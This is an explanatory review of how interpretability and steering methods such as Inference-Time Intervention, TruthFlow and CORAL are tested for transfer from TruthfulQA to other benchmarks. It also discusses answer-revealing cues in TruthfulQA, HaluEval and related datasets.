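# Evaluating interpretability and steering methods across several benchmarks

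## What does it mean to say that an interpretability method works in general?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Some methods for language models only read the numbers that the network computes along the way, for example to estimate whether a statement is true. Others change those numbers to make the model more truthful, more polite or less willing to help with a crime. The evidence that either kind of method works usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and often from only one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes most current work in the field as tailored to one task and one model, and gives this as the reason why the results are hard to build on.

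In a well-known attempt to make a language model more truthful, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, changed the activations of Meta's LLaMA-7B while it answered questions. They chose their settings using the TruthfulQA benchmark, then tried the same settings on three others: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. Whether this shows that the method "works in general" depends on what the phrase covers.

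### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. The last layer turns its activation into a probability for every possible next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Li and colleagues took 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labeled true or false, and recorded activations at the last token of each pair. They trained one probe for every attention head (a subunit of a layer that moves information between token positions). The best probe classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%, but for many heads the probes did no better than guessing. A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.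 Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that probes can succeed on activations with no causal link to the output, and recommend them only as a source of hypotheses.

Probes need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect which texts activate each feature. The dictionary depends on the training text, though. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on general web-style text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-style text had one.

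Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. The usual form is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a fixed direction called the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. Suppose a toy model has activations with three entries. Its average activation is (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) over a set of true statements and (0.2, 0.9, 0.2) over a set of false ones. The difference, v = (0.8, −0.4, 0), points from false to true. If h = (0.3, 1.0, −0.6) and α = 2, the later layers receive h′ = h + αv = (1.9, 0.2, −0.6). A probe that subtracts the second entry from the first and applies a sigmoid gives "true" a probability of 0.33 before the shift and 0.85 after. This increase is nearly guaranteed, because v points in almost the same direction as the probe's weights. Whether the model's answer changes depends on what the later layers do with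 h′.

Li and colleagues used a version of this addition in 48 attention heads, scaled it by how widely activations spread along each direction, and repeated it for every token the model generated. Their main score rose with the strength α and then fell. A fair test therefore needs an operating point, which is a strength and other settings fixed before the final tests. Some researchers instead report steerability, the rate at which the model's preference for the target answer grows with α. An input is anti-steerable if steering pushes the model away from the target answer.

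### Three claims that a single score can seem to support

Suppose a paper reports that adding v raised a model's score on a truthfulness benchmark. The narrowest reading is a score claim, that the method produces a gain (the score with the method minus the score without it, on the same items) for this model, these questions and this scoring rule. Supporting this claim requires a comparison with an arbitrary vector, since adding any vector might change the score. On LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues measured 30.5% without intervention, 31.2% with a random direction and 42.3% with the difference between the means of true and false activations, so the score claim is well supported here.

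A representation claim is stronger, because it says that v is the model's own variable for truth. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a steering result establishes only a "control handle", meaning that behaviour varies with α. The vector v may mix several concepts, other vectors may have the same effect, and the effect may run through a shortcut that the model does not ordinarily use. There was already a hint of this in the 2023 experiments. Li and colleagues also steered along the direction that their probes had learned, the one that best separates true from false, and got only 34.8%. Two directions could therefore reasonably be called the "truth direction", and the probe direction was less effective for steering.

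Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some writers use loosely. The figure is therefore not an error rate, and they do not describe it as one.

 They put the gap down to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field rather than to unreliable findings.

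The generality claim is that the effect holds over a stated range of datasets, formats, prompts and models. It can be true when the representation claim is false. For example, a vector that only makes a model cautious might reduce false statements on every dataset anyone tries, without having much to do with truth. The representation claim can also be true when the generality claim is false, since v might track truth but yield no gain on questions the model already answers correctly. Joshi and colleagues list transfer to new data as one kind of evidence for a representation claim. It is evidence, but the cautious vector's effect would transfer too.

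### The four benchmarks

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They wanted to test for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because such answers are common in its training text. They tried draft questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then added 380 questions without filtering them this way. TruthfulQA therefore tests for one weakness and is a poor sample of the questions people ask.

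In the benchmark's main task, the model writes an answer and a judge marks its truth and informativeness separately. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is always truthful, but it is marked as uninformative. The best model of 2021 gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The human baseline was 94% true and 87% both true and informative.

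TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice task, with true and false answers to each question, which is commonly scored with MC1 and MC2. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than every false one. MC2 is the total probability of the true answers divided by the total for all the answers. If a question has true answers at 0.02 and 0.01 and false ones at 0.04 and 0.03, it scores 0 on MC1 and 0.3 on MC2. The multiple-choice task has known flaws. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% with the question hidden.

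Redfield, Epstein and colleagues built *Natural Questions* (2019) from real, anonymised Google queries. Annotators marked the answer to each query on a Wikipedia page, or marked that the page had none. The public release has 307,373 training examples and 7,830 development examples, with another 7,842 held back for testing. Researchers who want short factual answers often use only part of the dataset, as in *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021). Li and colleagues report a set of 3,610 queries. Written answers are commonly scored by whether they exactly match a stored answer. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, got 4.1% right by this measure, as cited in *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019).

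Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built TriviaQA to test reading comprehension. It contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, with about six evidence documents for each question. Li and colleagues used both TriviaQA and Natural Questions "closed-book", without documents, which tests recall instead.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam meant to measure what models learned in training. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered its 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). They report 14,079 questions in the test portion, while *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports 14,042. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability, and random guessing gets 25% right on average.

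### Comparing probabilities and judging text

These scores come from two different procedures. In one, the researcher supplies the candidate answers, computes the probability of each by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and checks which is most probable. The model doesn't generate any text, so this takes little compute and needs no judge, but the result depends on the candidates. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write one plausible false answer per question and checked whether the true answer was more probable. A model can pass that test and still write a different wrong answer when it generates its own.

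In the other procedure, the model writes freely, and a person, a second model or a string match decides whether the text is correct. This is closer to real use, but the judge's errors affect the results. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to judge whether answers to TruthfulQA were true, and it agreed with human judges on 90–96% of answers from models it had not been trained on. Li and colleagues checked a judge of this type by hand and found that it slightly overrated truthfulness.

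How much a method appears to help can depend heavily on the metric, even when the model and benchmark stay the same. Steering LLaMA-7B with directions found on 5% of TruthfulQA raised its score for written answers (truth multiplied by informativeness) from 30.5% to 43.5%, but raised its multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

### What "general" can range over

The dataset on which researchers found a method's directions or settings is its source benchmark. Transfer is an effect on data, prompts or models other than those, without refitting. A claim of generality can extend in at least six directions:

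- Other datasets for the same concept, such as everyday factual questions after a set of misconceptions.
- Other answer formats: written answers as well as multiple choice.
- Other prompts, including different instructions, worked examples or a chat layout around the same question.
- Other languages. An English benchmark leaves this open.
- Other models, whether of another size, another family or another stage of training.
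- Unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, where the hope is that nothing changes.

A steering vector is specific to the activations of the model it came from. Another model may lay out its activations differently, or its activation vectors may have a different number of dimensions. Researchers therefore usually reuse the procedure for finding the vector and refit it on each new model. Showing that the procedure works on eight models is useful, but it is different from showing that one vector works on eight datasets.

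Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats the models in a study as a sample and asks what population they represent. He defines a model instance by its architecture, parameters and training data, and notes that prompts could be a further axis. He shows that a finding can generalise in one respect but not in another. He tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, using training runs with nine different random seeds per size. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more.

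A method's results can differ just as easily between datasets. In a hypothetical example, a steering vector makes a model decline half of all questions, whether or not it would have answered them correctly. Benchmark A has 100 questions about misconceptions and grades written answers for truth. The unsteered model gets 40 right. Steering changes 30 of its 60 false answers and 20 of its 40 right answers to "No comment", which counts as true, so the score rises from 40 to 70. Benchmark B has 100 trivia questions and requires an exact match, so the score falls from 80 to 40. A paper that used only A would report a gain of 30 points, and one that used only B would report a loss of 40. If B instead compared the probabilities of two supplied answers, the model couldn't decline, and its score might not change.

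Heterogeneity is real variation in the gain between benchmarks, beyond sampling error. Separating it from noise requires statistical tests. In this example, the gain varies because the share of answers that are both true and informative drops from 40% to 20% on benchmark A.

### Concept tests and damage checks

A second benchmark can serve as a concept test or a damage check. A concept test measures the same concept with new material, and the method should improve the score. A damage check measures side effects, meaning changes in anything other than the behaviour the method targets, and the score should stay the same. An unchanged score is therefore a failure on a concept test but a success on a damage check. If researchers choose between these readings only after seeing the score, they can count almost any result as a success.

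MMLU is hard to classify as either a concept test or a damage check. Li and colleagues included it among datasets "that relate to real-world truth", so they treated it as a concept test. Hendrycks and colleagues built it to measure knowledge and problem solving, and it would be a damage check for a vector meant to make a model polite. Even with a truthfulness vector, a gain on MMLU is hard to interpret. The score depends on the probabilities of four letters, so a vector that weakened a tendency to choose "A" could raise it without making the model more truthful. TriviaQA and Natural Questions are closer to the concept of truthfulness, although they mostly test whether a model can recall a fact, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids repeating a popular error.

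To check whether steering damaged the model, Li and colleagues measured two quantities on ordinary web text: cross-entropy, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far steering shifts the next-token probabilities. On Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, steering raised the share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6% but also raised cross-entropy from 2.63 to 3.36, a substantial side effect that the truth score alone would not have shown. Averages over web text can also miss damage to a narrow skill such as multi-step arithmetic, because little of the text involves it. A small change in cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence that such skills survived.

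## How was a truthfulness intervention first tested on other benchmarks?

Li and colleagues reported the transfer results of their method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), in a single table in 2023. Later papers copied the test, finding a direction on TruthfulQA and then checking whether it helped on Natural Questions, TriviaQA or MMLU. Some of those papers confirmed the original gains, while others found losses instead.

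### How ITI works

ITI is based on the idea that a model may contain information about whether an answer is true even when it writes a false one. If so, shifting the relevant activations towards "true" might make the output more truthful. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a probe on every attention head. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 probes. Each computes p = sigmoid(w · a), where a is the head's activation at the last token of a question-answer pair, w is a learned vector of weights, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is true.
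2. Rank the heads by how accurately their probes classify held-out pairs, and keep the top K.
3. In each of those K heads, subtract the mean activation for false answers from the mean for true answers and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction θ. Also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ.
4. While the model writes, replace each chosen head's activation a with a′ = a + ασθ, at every new token.

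The probes only decide where to intervene, and the direction comes from the difference between means.

Multiplying by σ scales the shift to each head's normal range. With α = 15, a head whose activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 along θ moves by 3.0, and a head with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves by 0.75. Li and colleagues tried a grid of values on TruthfulQA and chose K = 48 and α = 15. With these values, ITI changes fewer than 5% of the heads, but it shifts each one by 15 standard deviations, far outside the range in which a head normally operates.

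The term ασθ does not depend on the question, so the model gets the same push whether it was about to give a correct answer or repeat a misconception. Most of the later methods in this section try to fix this.

### The gain on TruthfulQA depended on the format

The largest improvement in the 2023 paper was for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. ITI raised its main score for written answers, truth multiplied by informativeness, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the same benchmark rose less, from 27.8% to 31.9%.

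The difference is probably due in part to the task formats. If steering raises the best true answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.03 while a false answer stays at 0.04, the multiple-choice score doesn't change even though the model has improved. When the model writes its own answer, changing a few early tokens can change the whole answer, and the model can use cautious wording that isn't among the multiple-choice options. The informativeness factor limits how much this caution can raise the score, but a partly hedged answer can still count as both true and informative.

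The intervention had a large effect on written answers and a small one on choices between given answers. Either effect might have transferred to other benchmarks, but Li and colleagues tested only whether the small one did.

### The transfer test

For the new benchmarks, Li and colleagues returned to LLaMA-7B and kept the 48 attention heads, the direction in each, and the intervention strength from TruthfulQA. MMLU is already multiple-choice, but Natural Questions and TriviaQA include only correct answers, so they used GPT-4 to generate false ones. For "Who wrote *Dracula*?", for example, the stored answer would be Bram Stoker, and GPT-4 might offer Mary Shelley.

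The TriviaQA score covers only a small part of that dataset's 95,000 question-answer pairs. OamPatel (2023) posted the test questions on Hugging Face as *iti_trivia_qa_val*, a file with between 1,000 and 10,000 rows.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | With ITI | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% | 4.7 | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% | 1.5 | 14% |
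| MMLU | 35.71% | 40.16% | 4.45 | 7% |

The last column divides the gain by the unsteered error rate. This changes the ranking because TriviaQA has the smallest gain in points, but the model made few errors there without steering.

Without steering, LLaMA-7B scored 46.6% on Natural Questions, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. It therefore picked GPT-4's false answers slightly more often than the true ones. The score depends on how plausible the false answers are to the model as well as on the facts the model has learned, so false answers from a different source would have produced a different baseline and perhaps a different gain from steering.

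Li and colleagues retuned nothing, so they could not fit the method to the new benchmarks. The questions also come from varied sources: misconceptions chosen by researchers, Google searches, trivia, and exams. A vector that had only picked up the quirks of TruthfulQA's 817 questions would have been unlikely to help on all of these. But two of the three transfer sets share one of those quirks, because their GPT-4 answers, like TruthfulQA's false answers, are designed to mislead the model.

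Several things remained open:

- All three transfer tests ask the model to choose among given answers, so they give no evidence about written ones.
- Li and colleagues ran them on one model, although they had also steered Alpaca and Vicuna on TruthfulQA.
- The table has no error bars, which matters most for the 1.5 points on TriviaQA.
- They reported the random-direction control only for TruthfulQA, so nobody can tell from the paper what a random vector would have gained on MMLU.

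Li and colleagues took these results only as a sign that ITI does no harm outside TruthfulQA and may help slightly. They wrote that ITI by itself is nowhere near enough to ensure truthful answers, and suggested testing it on more datasets next, ideally in a more realistic chat setting. This is close to treating the three benchmarks as checks for damage, where no gain would also have been a good result. Citing the table as proof of a general truth direction goes beyond what Li and colleagues claimed.

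### The multiple-choice gains recur on a later model

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, repeated the Natural Questions and TriviaQA tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and also tested their own method. It uses the same kind of probes as ITI but steers only when they detect likely falsehood. After each token, it averages the estimates of falsehood from the selected heads. If the average exceeds a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and generates them again with steering switched on, at a strength proportional to the estimate. With this backtracking, the score for written answers on TruthfulQA was 80.56%, compared with 66.50% for the unsteered model. When Cheng and colleagues steered only from the point of detection onwards, the score fell to 62.11%.

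The probes and vectors were fitted on TruthfulQA and reused directly on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The score was the share of probability given to the true answer. Plain ITI raised it from 49.54% to 56.50% on Natural Questions and from 61.22% to 66.49% on TriviaQA, while the selective method reached 59.25% and 67.55%. Both gains for plain ITI are larger than those reported in 2023, so the multiple-choice result does not appear to be specific to LLaMA-7B.

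However, the TriviaQA baselines are hard to reconcile, at 89.6% for the older model and 61.22% for the newer one. The scoring rules differ, since Li and colleagues counted how often the true answer scored highest, but a 28-point gap seems too large for that alone to explain. The two tests may also have used different false answers. The papers do agree on the sign of the effect.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that their probes and vectors capture "general real-world truth features". Two datasets in one format are not enough to support that claim about what the model represents. Their own parameter sweep also shows that steering settings that suit one format can be wrong for another. The multiple-choice scores kept improving as they steered more heads more strongly, while the score for written answers peaked at 18 heads and a strength of 60, then declined because the answers became less informative.

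### On written answers the sign reverses

In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the test that was missing in 2023 by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct write answers to the Natural Questions and TriviaQA items that Li and colleagues had released, 3,610 from each dataset. They also added HaluEval, which has 10,000 questions with correct answers and false ones generated by ChatGPT. They graded the model's answers for truth and informativeness, as on TruthfulQA.

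ITI lowered the model's share of true answers on all three benchmarks, from 57.78% to 49.22% on Natural Questions, from 64.02% to 58.56% on TriviaQA and from 36.74% to 25.76% on HaluEval. The combined score for truthfulness and informativeness fell further, for example from 33.86% to 16.13% on HaluEval.

The model lost on both truth and informativeness, more likely because the intervention damaged its recall or its ability to form a sensible answer than because it only became more evasive. Refusals count as true, so evasiveness alone should have raised the truth score while lowering informativeness. A multiple-choice test can miss this kind of damage because the researcher supplies the answers.

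This comparison is not enough to conclude that ITI transfers to multiple choice but not to writing, because the model changed along with the format. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Cheng and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat. A test that isolates the effect of format would run one model at one intervention strength on the same 3,610 questions in both formats.

Wang and colleagues designed their method, TruthFlow, in response to a problem they saw with ITI's fixed direction. For a set of questions, they computed the difference between the model's activations on a correct answer and on an incorrect one, then plotted these differences in two dimensions. Many pointed roughly the same way, but some pointed against the trend. A single vector would push the activations for those questions in the wrong direction, making the questions anti-steerable. A two-dimensional plot of a space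 with thousands of dimensions is weak evidence by itself, but the concern is reasonable. TruthFlow trains a second network to produce a separate vector for each question from the activation at the question's last token. It then keeps only the part of that vector along the 10 to 20 or so main directions in which true and false answers differ.

TruthFlow raised the combined TruthfulQA score of all six models Wang and colleagues tried, by between 1.3 and 15.0 points. On other benchmarks, it improved truth scores by 0.23 points on Natural Questions (about 8 answers out of 3,610), 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on HaluEval. Wang and colleagues describe this as a significant enhancement and as "remarkable generalizability", but the results support a more modest claim, that TruthFlow avoids the harm ITI does on these benchmarks. The result is good as a check for damage, but it is close to a null result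 as a test of whether the method captures a general concept of truthfulness, since the same model gained 13 points on TruthfulQA.

### MMLU

Of the gains reported in 2023, the one on MMLU has held up worst. Cheng and colleagues measured 60.2% accuracy on Llama-2-7B-Chat both with and without ITI. Their own method reached 62.4%, but they tuned its threshold and strength on this group of tasks, so the 2.2-point gain is not transfer in the sense of the 2023 test.

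*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) included ITI as a baseline on three other models of about 7 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary prompting with worked examples, ITI lowered MMLU accuracy from 61.34% to 59.02% for Mistral, from 73.19% to 70.42% for Qwen2.5 and from 50.84% to 48.91% for DeepSeek. It had almost no effect on reading comprehension, but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics problems by between 15 and 22 points.

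The table puts the changes under ITI side by side, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Li and colleagues: choice, LLaMA-7B | Cheng and colleagues: choice, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Wang and colleagues: written, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Miao and colleagues: choice, three 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +4.7 | +7.0 | −8.6 | not tested |
| TriviaQA | +1.5 | +5.3 | −5.5 | not tested |
| MMLU | +4.5 | 0.0 | not tested | −1.9 to −2.8 |

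Some of this spread may come from how each group ran ITI. Two of the papers steered the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on TruthfulQA itself, with opposite results. Cheng and colleagues report that ITI raised the combined score for written answers from 66.50% to 76.11%, while Wang and colleagues report a fall from 44.56% to 43.11%. They used different judges, which could account for the gap between the unsteered scores. But informativeness fell by 19 points in Cheng's test and by less than one in Wang's, which suggests that the two groups steered with very different strengths. Each paper also uses ITI as the baseline that its own method has to beat, and researchers have little reason to tune a baseline carefully, so a poor ITI score in such a paper is weaker evidence against ITI.

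Other researchers use MMLU only to check whether an intervention harms a model's other abilities. *LinEAS* (2025) fits its intervention on TruthfulQA and tracks MMLU accuracy as a sign of overfitting. With only 32 training examples, an earlier method called Lin-AcT scored below the unsteered model on TruthfulQA for two Qwen models. For Gemma2-2B, it failed completely on MMLU, which TruthfulQA scores alone would not reveal.

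### A method that does transfer, within one format

Miao and colleagues' method, CORAL, has the most consistent transfer record of the methods here. It works only on multiple-choice questions. For each option, a small neural network uses the model's activations to predict how far the option's probability is from its target of 1 for the correct answer or 0 for any other. CORAL then adds these predicted corrections to the probabilities. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the predicted corrections are −0.15, +0.25, −0.05 and −0.05. The new probabilities are 0.25, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.05, so the model's choice changes from the first option to the second.

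The formula from Miao and colleagues edits the output probabilities, not the activations, although they call this steering. In the terms used here, CORAL is a probe whose output overrides some of the model's choices. It shows that the activations contain usable information about correctness, but not that changing them would make the model write more truthfully.

They trained the network on 10,000 questions from two datasets, CommonsenseQA and RACE, and applied it without retraining to four others. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The paper's headline figure of 14% is a relative improvement, and the average gain is 7.6 points. The gains are very uneven:

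| New benchmark | Gain across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 12.8 to 15.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 9.6 to 11.6 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 1.1 to 5.6 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 0.8 to 3.8 |

The gains differed just as much between the two datasets that supplied the training questions, at 12.7 to 17.4 points on RACE but under 2 points on CommonsenseQA for every model. One possible reason is that ordinary scoring by probability handles the options in some benchmarks badly, for instance by favouring certain lengths or wordings, and that CORAL partly learned to correct this. Such a correction would transfer between multiple-choice tests and have little to do with truth. Miao and colleagues instead describe a "general-purpose correctness subspace", but their limitations section says that the learned direction is not fully independent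 of the task and that free-form answers remain untested.

### One truth direction or several

All the fixed-vector methods rely on a direction found on one kind of falsehood also working for others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests this more directly than the benchmark comparisons do. It separates directions that track truth within a single domain from one that tracks it across domains, then steers an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each. The test uses SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and pairs each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The wrong answers are taken from other questions in the benchmark, so the test doesn't depend on ones invented by GPT-4.

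Most of the domain-specific directions made the model favour the correct answer more, but the general direction had the opposite effect, with an average change of −0.07. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests this is because the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the model's preference for the correct answer even more, which fits that explanation.

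If this is right, it complicates the reasoning behind the 2023 test. A direction that classifies true and false statements in many domains worked worse here than a narrow direction from a domain that resembles the test, although the broad direction would seem to be the best choice for steering in a new domain. The result comes from one model and one dataset, again with a choice between two answers. One possible reading of the ITI results is that a vector from TruthfulQA may help on another benchmark to the extent that the errors there resemble popular misconceptions, as GPT-4's plausible false answers do more than a model's own mistakes in free writing. None of these experiments varies that resemblance while holding the model, format and steering strength fixed.

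## Can a gain come from flaws in the benchmark itself?

A multiple-choice score is only useful if a model has to know something to choose the right answer. If the right answers differ from the wrong ones in form, for example by being longer or beginning with "No" more often, anything that makes a model favour that form will raise its score. A steering vector could do this without making the model more truthful. Researchers have found such cues in TruthfulQA and several other benchmarks, and some cues appear in more than one.

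### Answering TruthfulQA without the question

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja worked on 256 questions from MC1, the TruthfulQA task with one right answer among several options. They found two tricks that need no knowledge of the subject. Since only one answer can be right, a test-taker can eliminate any answer that would make another one right too. The test-taker can also pick the answer least like the others.

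Both tricks work on the question "Can water be turned into wine?" The four options are that it can't, that miracles can do it, that Jesus did it, and simply that it can. If the miracles option were right, the last option would be right too. Only one option can be right, so the miracles option must be wrong, and the Jesus option is wrong for the same reason. Three of the four options also amount to yes, so the odd one out is "no", which is the correct answer.

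Random guessing gets 22.4% on these questions, and always choosing the odd one out gets 73%. Using whichever trick leaves fewer options, then guessing among those, gets 79.6% in theory. The best published score at the time was 80.8%. When Turner and Kurzeja had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the tricks with the question hidden, it scored 66.6%. The theoretical figures rely on Turner's hand labels, which contained a logical error. He says his figure for elimination alone, 49.2%, is probably slightly too high, and the 79.6% may be as well.

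A model can use these tricks only if it can compare the answer options. The original MC1 scoring measures the probability of each option separately, without showing the model the others, so neither trick can explain a steered model's gain under that scoring. But Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) point out in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that many people now show the model all the options and ask it to pick one, which makes comparison possible.

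Lin and Evans, two of the original creators of TruthfulQA, responded to the criticism with a binary version that pairs each correct answer with one incorrect answer, similar in length and format where possible. Scores on the old and new versions correlated very closely across models, and nearly all the models did better on the new one. Lin, Chua and Evans argue that if the extra options in the old version gave away the answer, capable models should have done better on that version. They conclude that models were probably not exploiting the flaw much, and Turner reports the same conclusion for models that get no worked examples in the prompt.

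Comparing the scores gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because guesses are more likely to be right with two options. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% on the binary version and about 53% on MC1. If clues in the options raised its success at guessing on MC1 from 22% to 40%, it would score 64%, still below 70%. A model could therefore rely heavily on the clues and still do better on the binary version. The close correlation is better evidence, since models that exploited the clues to different degrees would have ranked differently on the two versions.

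### Wording still gives away answers in the binary version

When a question has only two options, neither is the odd one out, but an answer's wording can still hint at whether it is correct. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging by the Cover*. They described each of the 1,580 answers in the binary version by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, how much it hedges, its length, its average word length, and how rarely it repeats words. They then trained a logistic regression on these features alone. Without the question, it classified 68.9% of held-out answers correctly. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, was 0.715, where guessing gives 0.5.

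Negation provides most of the signal. "No" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. The questions concern misconceptions, so the right answer is often that nothing happens or that the thing doesn't exist, and the imbalance isn't simply the result of careless writing. But a model that has learned to deny the premise of a question will do well on this benchmark and badly on a quiz whose premises are sound.

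More powerful classifiers get higher scores, but those scores are harder to interpret. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between the binary answers without the question, and it reached 83%. Some of that accuracy probably comes from knowledge, since a model can tell that watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system and don't grow in the stomach without reading the question. The six-feature classifier has no such knowledge, so its lower score is cleaner evidence of a flaw. On MMLU, the answers-only model got 39%, where guessing gives 25%. Chandak and colleagues also note that a model does not necessarily use these shortcuts when it can see the question.

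To reduce the leak, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to it. Their procedure gives each pair the score

b = Σ |weight| × |gap|

where the weight is how much the classifier relies on a feature and the gap is the difference between the two answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum counts only features on which the pair leans the same way as the whole dataset. Suppose correct answers tend to contain more negations and more words, and the classifier gives these features weights of 0.8 and 0.1. A pair whose correct answer is two standard deviations higher on negation but one lower on length scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Its length adds nothing because it goes against the trend. The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, and repeats until the AUC is low enough. It then restores any pairs that it can add back without exceeding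 the limit.

The result, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 of the 790 pairs and has an AUC of 0.528. Its ranking of 14 open models is close to the full set's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.915 (1 means identical order). Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so the cleaning changed the ranking slightly more than a typical random cut. The cleaning also changed the mix of topics. It kept only 1 of 10 politics questions and 6 of 22 on superstitions, but 78 of 100 on general misconceptions.

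A low AUC on six features doesn't rule out other cues. Other researchers made GoldenSwag by filtering HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, partly to remove questions that models could answer from the options alone. When Chandak and colleagues trained their answers-only model on each, it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

### When several benchmarks share a cue

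Testing on more benchmarks can help guard against the quirks of any one, but not against a flaw they all share. Suppose a vector had no real effect. On four independent benchmarks, all four scores would rise by luck about one time in 16. But if all four benchmarks rewarded longer answers, a vector that favoured length could raise every score every time, and the agreement would look like strong evidence that the vector worked as intended.

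Some benchmarks share a cue because they share questions. *HaluEval* (2023) describes a filter that kept the ChatGPT-written false answers that were harder to detect, but the filter left an obvious difference in length. In the question-answering part, false answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. The six-feature classifier has an AUC of 0.973 there, which drops to 0.544 without the length-related features. Another benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from this part of HaluEval. Namjoo and colleagues show that the copied examples have almost the same leak, with an AUC of 0.971, so good results on both benchmarks are not two independent results.

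The length gap matters when a model judges or chooses between HaluEval's stored answers. It doesn't directly affect tests where the model writes its own answers to HaluEval's questions, as in the TruthFlow experiments.

Benchmarks with different questions can also share a scoring flaw. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting false answers on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark used here without its passages. Earlier work often labelled an answer false if it shared too few words with the reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. This labelling penalises long answers. In one of their analyses, it consistently marked answers of more than 100 tokens as false, whether or not they were accurate.

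One of the detectors, EigenScore, compares a model's activations across several answers to the same question. With ROUGE labels on a Mistral model, its AUC was 0.873 on Natural Questions, 0.803 on SQuAD and 0.775 on TriviaQA. With labels from a language-model judge, which agreed much better with people, the AUCs fell to 0.669, 0.648 and 0.652. The detector was still better than guessing, but the flawed ROUGE labels had inflated its results on all three datasets. EigenScore also correlated with answer length, at 0.83 on a Llama model and 0.89 on Mistral.

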